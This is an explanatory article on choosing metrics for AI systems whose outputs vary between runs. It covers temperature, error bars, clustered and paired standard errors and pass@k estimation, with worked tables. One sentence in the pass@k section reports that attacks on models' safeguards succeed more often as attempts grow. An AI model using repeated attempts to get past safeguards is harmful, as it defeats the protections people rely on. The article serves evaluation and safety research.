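# Choosing metrics for AI systems whose outputs vary from run to run

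## What a score means when the same question gets different answers

An evaluation of an AI system grades its responses to a set of questions or tasks and reports a score, most often the percentage that are correct. This score is harder to interpret for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, even under the same settings. A score from a single pass through the questions is therefore an estimate, and evaluators have to decide what it should estimate.

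The choice of metric can change the score substantially. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) studied a deployed system that searches product documentation to answer questions about products. They asked it each of 739 questions ten times and checked whether it found the page with the answer. It found the page in 61.5% of all attempts. It found the page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, and all ten times for 50.9%. All three figures are correct and come from the same 7,390 attempts.

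### Where the variation comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, compare the draw to rolling a die. In their example, which uses a toy vocabulary of four words, the most likely word to follow "So long and thanks for" is "all". Its probability is 44%, so some other word comes next more than half the time.

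A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. A temperature below one widens the gaps between the scores and so favours the leading word, while a temperature above one narrows the gaps. In Jurafsky and Martin's example the probabilities come out like this:

| Next word | Score | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
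|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 95% | 59% | 44% | 27% |
| the | 0.9 | 5% | 32% | 33% | 26% |
| your | 0.1 | about 0% | 7% | 15% | 24% |
| that | −0.5 | about 0% | 2% | 8% | 23% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely word approaches one, until the model always picks that word. Developers rarely want this, because the resulting text tends to be generic and repetitive. Setting the temperature to zero also doesn't remove the variation in practice, since the computations behind the probabilities can differ slightly from one run to the next. Some recent models no longer offer the option. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature other than the default, and Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave the setting out.

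Much of this variation is harmless, because many wordings express the same answer. When Gupta and colleagues compared repeated answers to the same question, the answers averaged 0.90 for similarity in meaning but only 0.49 for overlap in wording.

In a long task, by contrast, an early difference can change everything after it. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools, for example to search files, run commands or fill in web forms, and the result of each action becomes part of the text from which the model continues. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces a case in SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real open-source software. The task was to add a method to one component of Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs of the same agent, both at temperature zero, produced the same first 93 tokens. Then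 one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". Neither phrase was a mistake, but the first led to a search inside a single file, and that run put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second led to a search of a whole directory and a closer reading of the code, and that run succeeded.

The Django case is one example from a very large collection of runs, but its timing is typical. Pairs of runs in the study generally diverged within the first 1% of their length. Gupta and colleagues also looked at where runs diverged in pairs whose answers differed in substance. In 43.9% of those pairs, the runs first differed in how they searched, and in 20.1% the difference was just how many searches the agent launched in parallel in its first round. Only 18.0% of the pairs had matching searches and diverged in the writing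 of the answer. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents operate business software, scores varied most on tasks that span several applications and least on simple operations in one application, presumably because more decisions give an early split more chances to compound.

### Runs, questions and success rates

A test, or benchmark, is a collection of questions. A question can be a task that takes an agent many steps. A run is one attempt by a system at one question, and repeated runs use the same input and settings. Usage varies between sources. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software teams, uses "task" for a question and "trial" for a run, while some papers use "run" for one complete pass through a test.

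The grader decides whether an answer is correct. It can be a test program, an answer key, a person or another model. With agents, the verdict can depend on what the grader checks. In Anthropic's example, a travel agent program may end by reporting that it has booked a flight, but the result that counts is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent. An agent's score measures the model and the scaffold together. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) also counts the tools, instructions, stopping rule and budget as part of what is being evaluated. A claim about the model alone would need more evidence, such as tests of several models in each scaffold and each model in several scaffolds. "System" therefore means the whole configuration here.

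A system's per-question success rate, written p, is the probability that it succeeds on a given question in a single run. It might be 90% on one question and 50% on another. Nobody can observe p directly, but it can be estimated from repeated runs, just as a coin's bias can be estimated from repeated tosses. Averaging p over all the questions in a test gives the average success rate, which many papers call pass@1.

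### The quantity, the metric and the estimate

Discussions of scores often conflate the target quantity, the metric, and the estimate. The target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand, is what the evaluator wants to know, such as how often a customer's question will get a correct answer on the first attempt. The metric is the formula that expresses this quantity, here the average success rate. The estimate is the number the evaluator computes from a finite set of runs. If a system answers 412 of 500 questions correctly in one pass, the estimate is 82.4%.

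It is easy to confuse a metric with an estimate of it, partly because the two often share a name. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that pass@1 is defined as a probability, but most researchers run an agent once per task and report the fraction of successes as its pass@1. Running the tasks again would give a somewhat different fraction, even though the probability is the same. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, describes how this could affect a hypothetical ranking of ten models. A colleague repeats the evaluation a day later with small changes in procedure, including a new random seed, and the top two models swap places even though neither has changed.

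The gap between the target quantity and the metric is harder to notice because nothing in the data reveals it. Suppose a leaderboard reports the success rate on its own mix of tasks. A buyer whose work contains far more of one kind of task wants the success rate on a different mix, and a buyer on a tight budget wants to know which system does best at a given cost. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* treats these as separate quantities that can be estimated from the same runs, and warns against reading a ranking by one as a ranking by another. *New Report*, an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a related distinction between success on exactly the questions in the test (benchmark accuracy) and success on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). A single percentage can describe either, and its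 uncertainty depends on which one the evaluator means.

More runs bring the estimate closer to the metric's true value, but they don't fix a metric that measures the wrong quantity. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter uses the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Taking the temperature a hundred times with it would only make the wrong reading more precise.

### Two systems with the same average

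Two systems can have the same average success rate but differ in how consistently they answer each question. In an invented example, system A has an 80% chance of success each time it answers a question, while system B always succeeds on 80% of the questions and always fails on the rest. Both have an average success rate of 80%. The table shows one possible result of running each system five times on each of ten questions, with a tick for a success and a cross for a failure.

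| Question | System A, runs 1 to 5 | A's successes | System B, runs 1 to 5 | B's successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 5 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 5 |
| 2 | ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 4 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 5 |
| 3 | ✗ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ | 3 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 5 |
| 4 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 5 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 5 |
| 5 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ | 4 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 5 |
| 6 | ✗ ✗ ✓ ✓ ✗ | 2 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 5 |
| 7 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 5 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 5 |
| 8 | ✓ ✗ ✓ ✗ ✓ | 3 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 5 |
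| 9 | ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ | 4 | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | 0 |
| 10 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 5 | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | 0 |
| Correct in each run | 8, 7, 9, 8, 8 | 40 of 50 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 40 of 50 |

After run 1 alone, each system has eight successes out of ten, so an evaluator could not tell them apart. Five runs show the difference, but they can also mislead. Question 6 looks hard for System A because it succeeded only twice in five runs, but its true success rate is 0.8 on every question. At that rate, at least one of the ten questions will have two or fewer successes almost half the time.

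Whether the difference matters depends on the user. A programmer with an automatic check for correct code can rerun System A until it has solved all ten questions, but System B will never solve questions 9 and 10. A company that answers customers directly has more reason to prefer System B, because it can find out which questions fail and pass them to its staff, provided it can recognise such questions when they come in. System A can get any question wrong, and a customer who asks twice may get two different answers. The two systems are worth the same to someone who asks each question once, cannot check the answer and loses the same amount from every error, so that person needs only the average score.

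Real systems fall between these patterns. If the documentation system of Gupta and colleagues had resembled System A, with a 61.5% chance on every question, it would have found the right page at least once in ten runs for practically every question, and in all ten runs for fewer than 1% of them. If it had resembled System B, all three of its figures would have been 61.5%. The actual figures of 69.4% and 50.9% put it much nearer to System B. The page turned up every time for about half of the questions, never for about 31%, and in some runs but not others for the remaining 18.5%. (Ten runs cannot separate "always" from "nearly always", so the true share of variable questions is probably somewhat larger.)

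NIST found a similar contrast between two groups of questions. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from question to question, which is a milder form of System B's pattern. The results on the logic problems were closer to System A's pattern.

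### Error bars and confidence

Four more terms recur in disputes about scores. The standard error is the typical distance, due to chance, between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, built by a method that captures the true quantity in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. The other two terms apply to systems that give a confidence score with each answer. Calibration is how closely those scores match the observed success rate. In a well-calibrated system, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

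### Which number to report

Evaluators summarize varying results in five main ways. Some report the average success rate with an error bar. Others report the chance of at least one success in several attempts (pass@k) or the chance that every attempt succeeds (pass^k). Anthropic says the choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on the product's needs, while Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting both with the average. A fourth approach uses a wider set of measures. Princeton researchers, in a comment to NIST, call accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and cite a study that applied twelve reliability metrics to 14 frontier models. The fifth approach measures rare and severe failures separately, on the grounds that one disastrous error can outweigh many ordinary successes but barely change the average.

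Part of the disagreement is about how the score will be used, as with the programmer and the company. The rest is about issues that remain even after the purpose is stated. One is whether the test questions are themselves the target or a sample from something larger. Another is how much scores vary, and whether a limited budget should go to more runs or more questions. The others are whether a system's stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether the score measures the ability readers think it measures.

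## The case for the average success rate with an error bar

The simplest option is to report the average success rate with a measure of its uncertainty. The first full statement of this position came from Anthropic, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller (2024) argued there that an evaluation is an experiment and that researchers should analyse it with the methods other sciences use for experiments. At the time, developers usually printed the highest score in bold without testing whether its lead could be due to chance. Miller named two exceptions, the ranking site Chatbot Arena and Meta's report on its Llama 3 models.

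Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an infinite, unseen population. The goal is to estimate the system's average score over that population, which NIST would call its generalized accuracy. Some evaluators dispute this assumption, and the formulas built on it need many questions to be reliable.

### Why the average

One practical advantage of the average success rate is that it is unbiased, even with a single run per question. If an evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times, the scores would average out to the true rate.

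The average success rate is also additive. A system with an average of 80% will succeed on about 800 of 1,000 similar requests, however its successes are spread over the questions. Averages for parts of a test are just as easy to combine. If a system succeeds on 90% of billing questions and 60% of technical ones, a company with equal numbers of both can expect 75%, and a company with four billing questions for every technical one can expect 84%.

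One run per question is enough to estimate the average success rate, but estimating how often a system succeeds ten times in a row takes many runs of each question.

Finally, the average success rate determines expected value when all successes are worth the same and all failures cost the same. If a success saves a company $10 and a failure costs it $20, System A and System B, which both succeed 80% of the time, are each worth 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $20 = $4 per request.

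### Two sources of error

Miller's analysis starts by splitting the score on each question into two parts:

score = per-question success rate + random remainder

If a system's success rate on a question is 0.8, a correct answer (scored 1) leaves a remainder of +0.2, and an incorrect answer (scored 0) leaves a remainder of −0.8. Over many runs, the remainders average out to zero.

The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For a right-or-wrong question with success rate p, the variance from run to run is p × (1 − p), or 0.16 when p is 0.8. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, combines this with the differences between questions:

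variance of a score = variance of p across questions + average of p × (1 − p)

The variance of p across questions measures question noise, the variation that comes from which questions the test happens to contain. The average of p × (1 − p) measures run noise, the variation between runs on the same questions. Adding the two, dividing by the number of questions, n, and taking the square root gives the standard error of the average.

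An evaluator doesn't need to know either part to calculate the standard error, because the observed scores already contain both. With one run per question and right-or-wrong grading, the formula reduces to

standard error = √(average × (1 − average) / n)

For the earlier example of 412 correct answers out of 500, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 82.4% success rate, from 79.1% to 85.7%.

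On a test of 100 questions, Systems A and B have the same standard error after one run of each question, but for opposite reasons:

| | Variance across questions | Variance from run to run | Standard error, one run each | Standard error, four runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 0.16 | 4 points | 2 points |
| System B | 0.16 | 0 | 4 points | 4 points |

When answers are scored right or wrong, the variance from the runs and the variance from the choice of questions always add up to average × (1 − average). Any two systems that average 80% will therefore have the same standard error after a single pass, and that pass can't show how much of the error comes from each source.

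### Adding runs

Under Miller's procedure, an evaluator runs every question K times, averages the K scores for each question, and then calculates the standard error from those n question averages. Averaging divides the variance from run to run by K but doesn't change the variance across questions.

Four runs reduce System A's variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and halve its standard error, because each run is a fresh draw that adds information. System B's later runs only repeat its first, so they cannot show whether another 100 questions would also have included exactly 20 that it cannot answer, which is the remaining uncertainty about System B.

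Miller works through a case between these extremes, in which the per-question success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance across questions is then 1/12, and the average run-to-run variance is 1/6. The table adds the standard errors for a test of 100 questions, and its last column shows the result of a common mistake.

| Runs per question | Variance from questions | Variance from runs | Total | Reduction | Correct standard error | Standard error if all answers are pooled |
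|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 | none | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 4.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 4 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 6 | 1/12 | 1/36 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 3.3 points | 2.0 points |
| No limit | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 | 2/3 | 2.9 points | 0 points |

Two runs remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds. Miller's rule is to stop adding runs once the variance from run-to-run differences is small compared with the variance across questions.

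The last column wrongly treats 100 questions with four runs each as 400 independent answers. Four answers to one question share that question's difficulty, so they provide less information than answers to four different questions. Pooling divides both variances by K, but only the run-to-run variance should be. For System A the pooled figure is right because all its questions are equally difficult. For System B pooling gives a standard error of 2 points instead of 4, and with enough runs the pooled standard error would approach zero.

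An evaluator can make the opposite mistake by repeating the whole test five times and using the spread of the five overall scores as the error bar. That spread contains only run noise. System B would score the same every time, so its error bar would be zero.

For some tests, Miller offers a way to eliminate run noise. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, the evaluator can use the probability the model assigns to the correct option as the score. (Miller advises against lowering the temperature to eliminate the noise.) Scoring by probability has become less useful as models have begun to reason at length before answering. In *Jais 3*, a report on a family of Arabic language models, the Jais Team (2026) stopped scoring by option probabilities because the method does not fit the way people use reasoning models. The team had its models write out full answers and used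 another model to grade them.

### Questions that come in groups

The standard formula assumes that an evaluator draws each question independently. Pooled runs violate this assumption, and so do groups of related questions, which many tests contain. For example, a reading test may ask sixteen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. Statisticians call such a group a cluster.

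The remedy is the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. It starts with the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same cluster:

clustered error² = ordinary error² + (1/n²) × sum over pairs of (score₁ − average) × (score₂ − average)

The sum counts each pair in both orders. A product is positive when both scores are above the average or both are below it. If scores within a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products add up to a large positive number and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out and the standard error stays about the same. The same formula corrects the pooling mistake. With each question's four runs treated as a cluster, System B's 400 answers again give a standard error of 4 points.

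Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
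| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a standard error three times as large is equivalent to losing about eight ninths of the test. DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. MGSM's 2,500 questions gave about as much as 700 independent ones, which is more than its 250 distinct problems, so the translations added some information.

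The Llama 3 report is one of the few to include confidence intervals. Miller concluded that its intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow because they ignored clusters. Its intervals for tests that give partial credit were too wide because Meta had used the formula for right-or-wrong scores.

### Comparing two systems

People mostly use scores to compare systems. If two evaluators test two systems separately, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. If each score has a standard error of 4 points, the difference has a standard error of 5.7 points.

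When both systems have answered the same questions, a paired comparison can do better. The evaluator subtracts one system's score from the other's on each question and calculates the standard error of those differences. The result is the same as

paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two systems' scores across questions. A hard question tends to pull both scores down, and subtraction removes the part they share. Since most models find many of the same questions hard, Miller calls the gain in precision "free".

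To show its size, Miller imagines two models whose scores contain no run noise, are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Each model's variance is 1/12, so the unpaired variance is 1/6 before division by the number of questions. The paired formula subtracts 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 and leaves 1/12, half the unpaired figure. (The paper prints 1/9 and a saving of one third, but this is an arithmetic slip.)

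Pairing doesn't reduce the standard error when comparing System A with System B, because all questions are equally hard for System A, so the two systems' scores on individual questions are uncorrelated. It helps a lot when a developer compares System B with an improved version of itself. Suppose the new version answers three of the 20 questions that System B fails and still answers the other 80. The gain is 3 points, with a standard error of 5.5 points if the evaluator compares the overall scores but 1.7 points if the evaluator pairs the questions.

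Miller's main example shows how these corrections can change the conclusion of a comparison. It compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on a mathematics test (MATH), a programming test (HumanEval) and MGSM.

| Test | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
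| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Dreadnought leads on two of the three tests, and by wider margins, but only Galleon's lead on MATH is statistically significant, meaning that its confidence interval excludes zero. HumanEval has too few questions to establish a gap of three points. On MGSM, Dreadnought's lead would be more than twice its standard error, and would look significant, if the standard error were not adjusted for the clusters of translated questions.

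### How many questions a comparison needs

The same mathematics can show in advance whether a test is large enough. An evaluator chooses the smallest gap worth detecting, an acceptable rate of false alarms and an acceptable chance of missing a real gap. With 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detection, the formula is

questions needed = 7.85 × variance of the difference on one question / gap²

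Detecting a 3-point gap between the two models in the correlation example takes about 730 questions. Miller gives 969 because the earlier mistake carries over, and recommends that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions.

That recommendation assumes scores without run noise. If each model answers each question only once, right or wrong, run noise raises the variance of the difference from 1/12 to 5/12. Reliably detecting a real gap of 3 points then takes about 3,600 questions, and a test of 1,000 would often miss it. More runs per question recover some of the lost sensitivity. On a test of 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest gap the evaluator can reliably detect from about 13 points to about 7.

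### How developers report their scores

Reporting has improved unevenly since 2024. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) introduced a free software library that computes confidence intervals and paired comparisons from question-by-question results. Chandrahas still described reporting a single accuracy figure, without testing whether a gap could be noise, as the dominant practice.

To show the consequences, Chandrahas reanalysed nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. The scores came from the Llama 3 report and ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not statistically significant after a correction that demands stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Each would have passed an ordinary test at the 5% level on its own, but a ranking of nine models involves 36 comparisons, and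 about two of those would pass by chance if all nine models were equally good. Three is an upper limit on the number of non-significant gaps, because a paired comparison might have confirmed more of the gaps but needed question-by-question results, which were not public.

Anthropic's reports have adopted part of Miller's advice. According to Digital Applied (2026), the system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks) for Claude Fable 5 gives scores averaged over five trials unless it notes otherwise. Averaging over five trials cuts run-to-run variance to a fifth but does not reduce question noise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also accounts for uncertainty when comparing models, describing Mythos 5.1's net accuracy on factual questions as slightly below Mythos 5's but "within error bars".

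Comparisons between companies are harder. Anthropic takes most of its competitors' scores from their own publications or from public leaderboards. An overall score from another company's report can't be used in a paired comparison, which needs the result on every question. The two companies may also have used different scaffolds and numbers of runs.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 illustrates the problem. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI put Astra 5.2 points ahead of its predecessor and 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI noted that Fable's leaderboard results exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model. Astra's and Fable's averages may therefore cover different tasks, and a paired comparison would have to drop those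 nine from Astra's results too. OpenAI also reported that a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, came within 0.5 points of Astra on a programming test.

Under the assumptions of Miller's example, detecting a gap of 5.2 points would take about 240 questions if there were no run noise, or about 1,200 with one run per question. Detecting a gap of half a point would take about 26,000 questions without run noise, or about 130,000 with one run per question. Sol's half-point deficit is best read as a tie unless the test had a very large number of questions or the two models' results were very closely correlated.

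Rounding also makes small gaps between scores uncertain. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60 points and Claude Opus 5.5 59 on an index that combines several tests. If both scores are rounded to the nearest whole number, the unrounded gap could be anything from almost zero to almost two points, even before accounting for noise.

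### When failures differ in cost

The main objection to the average success rate is that failures often differ in cost, and better error bars do not address this. Suppose a company receives 100 kinds of request equally often. A failure costs $1 in 95 of them and $1,000 in the other five, which involve large payments. Systems A and B both have an average success rate of 80%. System A fails a fifth of the time on every kind, so its failures cost about $1,019 per 100 requests. System B always fails on 20 kinds and succeeds on the rest. Its failures cost $20 per 100 requests if none of those 20 kinds involve large payments, and $5,015 if all five payment kinds are among them.

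A defender of averages can reasonably reply that evaluators could average costs instead of successes. Miller's formulas apply to any score with a finite variance, so an evaluator could score every run in dollars and report the mean with a standard error. The objection would then apply only to counting all failures equally. But someone has to put a price on each failure. And when a few rare failures account for most of the cost, a test of ordinary size may contain none of them, which would make both the mean and its error bar far too small.

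The reply also assumes that the value of one run does not depend on the others. A programmer who can check ten attempts and keep the best needs only one to succeed. A company that needs the same request handled correctly every day for a month can lose the whole benefit if one run fails. Systems A and B differ greatly in value for both users, but measuring their 80% averages more precisely would not show the difference.

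## The case for counting success in at least one of several attempts

For the programmer who needs only one of ten attempts to work, the natural metric is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, averaged over the questions. If a system's success rate on a question is p, all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for that question

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

System A's chance of failing a question five times in a row is 0.2^5, or 0.032%, so its pass@5 is 99.97%. System B's pass@5 is 80%, the same as its average, because extra runs never help on the questions it always fails. An evaluator has to apply the formula to each question before averaging, because applying it to System B's overall 80% would give 99.97% instead of the correct 80%.

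### Where the metric came from

The idea comes from code generation. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, built a system that turns a line-by-line description of a program into C++. The system tried different translations until one compiled and passed a set of public tests, or until it used up its budget of attempts. Hidden tests then helped decide whether the program was correct. The share of problems solved, which they called "success rate at B" for a budget of B attempts, rose from about 25% with one attempt to 44.7% with 100.

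*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made the name pass@k standard. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python, on 164 hand-written problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. Programmers also rarely get code right the first time, and Chen and colleagues saw repeated attempts as a rough stand-in for a programmer's cycle of writing and fixing code.

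Pass@k is most useful when a cheap and reliable check, such as a test suite or a proof checker, can pick out a correct answer. Users can then achieve the measured success rate in practice, and the metric can show that a weaker system is better value. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a cheap DeepSeek model five attempts at each problem in a software repair test. It solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, solved 26.7% for $51 with one attempt per problem.

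Pass@k also suits cases in which one success is enough. An attacker needs to exploit only one vulnerability, as Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) point out in *CWE-bench*, and a working exploit proves that the attempt succeeded. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities use the metric because a single success can cause harm. A system that succeeds in only 2% of attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success in fifty. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that attacks on models' safeguards also become more likely to succeed as the number of attempts grows.

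### Estimating pass@k

An evaluator doesn't know p, so has to estimate pass@k from a finite number of runs. The obvious method is to run each question k times and record whether any run succeeded. This estimate is unbiased but noisy, because each question contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues instead ran each question n times, with n larger than k (n was 200, for k up to 100), and counted the successes, c.

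Suppose someone then picks k of the n runs at random. There are C(n, k) possible picks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A pick contains no success only if all k runs come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) picks of that kind. The share of picks with at least one success is therefore

estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Any k of the runs are statistically equivalent to k new runs, so the probability that all k fail is (1 − p)^k. The formula averages over every possible choice of k runs, and an average of unbiased estimates is also unbiased.

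If a question has three successes in ten runs and k is 5, there are 252 ways to pick five runs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. Estimating p as 3/10 and putting it into the original formula gives a lower figure, 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832. This is equivalent to putting each run back before drawing the next, so the same failed run can be drawn several times. Without replacement, each failure drawn leaves fewer behind, and the chance of five failures is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6 = 0.083, about half the 0.168 obtained with replacement.

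For a system with a true success rate of 0.3, the shortcut gives the correct pass@5 of 0.832 only when exactly three of ten runs succeed, and the number of successes will vary from one set of ten runs to another. The table shows what each method gives for every possible number of successes.

| Successes in ten runs | Chance of this result if p = 0.3 | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
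| 0 | 2.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.1% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 23.3% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 0.996 | 0.969 |
| 6 or more | 4.7% | 1 | 0.990 or more |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 0.832 | 0.760 |

The unbiased estimates average to the true value, while the shortcut comes out seven points too low. Chen and colleagues found that some gap remains even with more than 5,000 runs. A system can therefore seem to improve just because someone ran it more often.

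The estimator needs at least k runs per question, and *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends two to four times as many for a stable result. According to *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026), n runs per question cannot determine pass@k for any k larger than n without extra assumptions, even if the test has unlimited questions. One run per question, for example, cannot distinguish System A's pass@5 of 99.97% from System B's 80%.

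### How the score grows with k

Brown and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts per problem and found that pass@k (which they call coverage) kept rising for almost every model. On the software repair test, a DeepSeek model went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best published single-attempt score at the time was 43%.

Retries were still narrowing gaps between models in 2026. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the small model Tmax-9B trailed the larger GLM-5.2 on command-line tasks by 17.7 points with one attempt and by 8.0 points with 32. The gains from extra attempts can also shrink quickly. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of visual software development, GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game tasks on its first attempt. A second attempt brought the total to 17 and a third to 18.

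How much a system gains from extra attempts depends on how its successes are spread across tasks, as results on CWE-bench show. In each of the benchmark's 250 tasks, an agent must find and repair security flaws in real software without being told what or where the flaws are. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave each agent four attempts per task.

| Model | Tasks passed every time | Passed one to three times | Never passed | pass@1 | pass@4 | Cost per attempt |
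|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 132 | 66 | 52 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 44 | 68 | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92 | 92 | 66 | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

Of the three, GPT-6 Astra is the most like System B. It leads the study in the number of tasks passed on every attempt, but retries add little. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is 6.6 points behind it before retries and two tasks ahead after them. A difference of two tasks out of 250 is best read as a tie, but DeepSeek achieves it at about 1% of the price.

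### Why the hardest questions decide the curve

If p is the chance that a single attempt at a question succeeds, each extra attempt multiplies the chance that all attempts fail by 1 − p. Ten attempts leave a 0.1% chance of total failure when p is 0.5, and a 99% chance when p is 0.001. After a few attempts, nearly all the remaining failures come from the hardest questions.

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a toy example with three questions. One system has success rates of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another has 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. Their scores work out as follows:

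| k | Rates 0.001, 0.7, 0.9 | Rates 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 13% |
| 10 | 67% | 67% |
| 100 | 70% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 100% |

The system with the far lower average wins at large k because it has no question as hard as the other's hardest.

A real test may contain many questions with very low success rates, some much lower than others. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that this explains why, in the data of Brown and colleagues, the failure rate of the whole test falls only as a power law in k, even though the failure rate on each question falls exponentially, which is much faster. Under a power law, halving the failures takes a fixed multiple of the attempts so far, rather than a fixed number of extra attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives this multiple as 2^(1/α), where a smaller α means more very hard questions. With α at 0.5, every halving takes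 four times as many attempts. Questions that a system can never solve also cap its score, as they do for System B at 80%.

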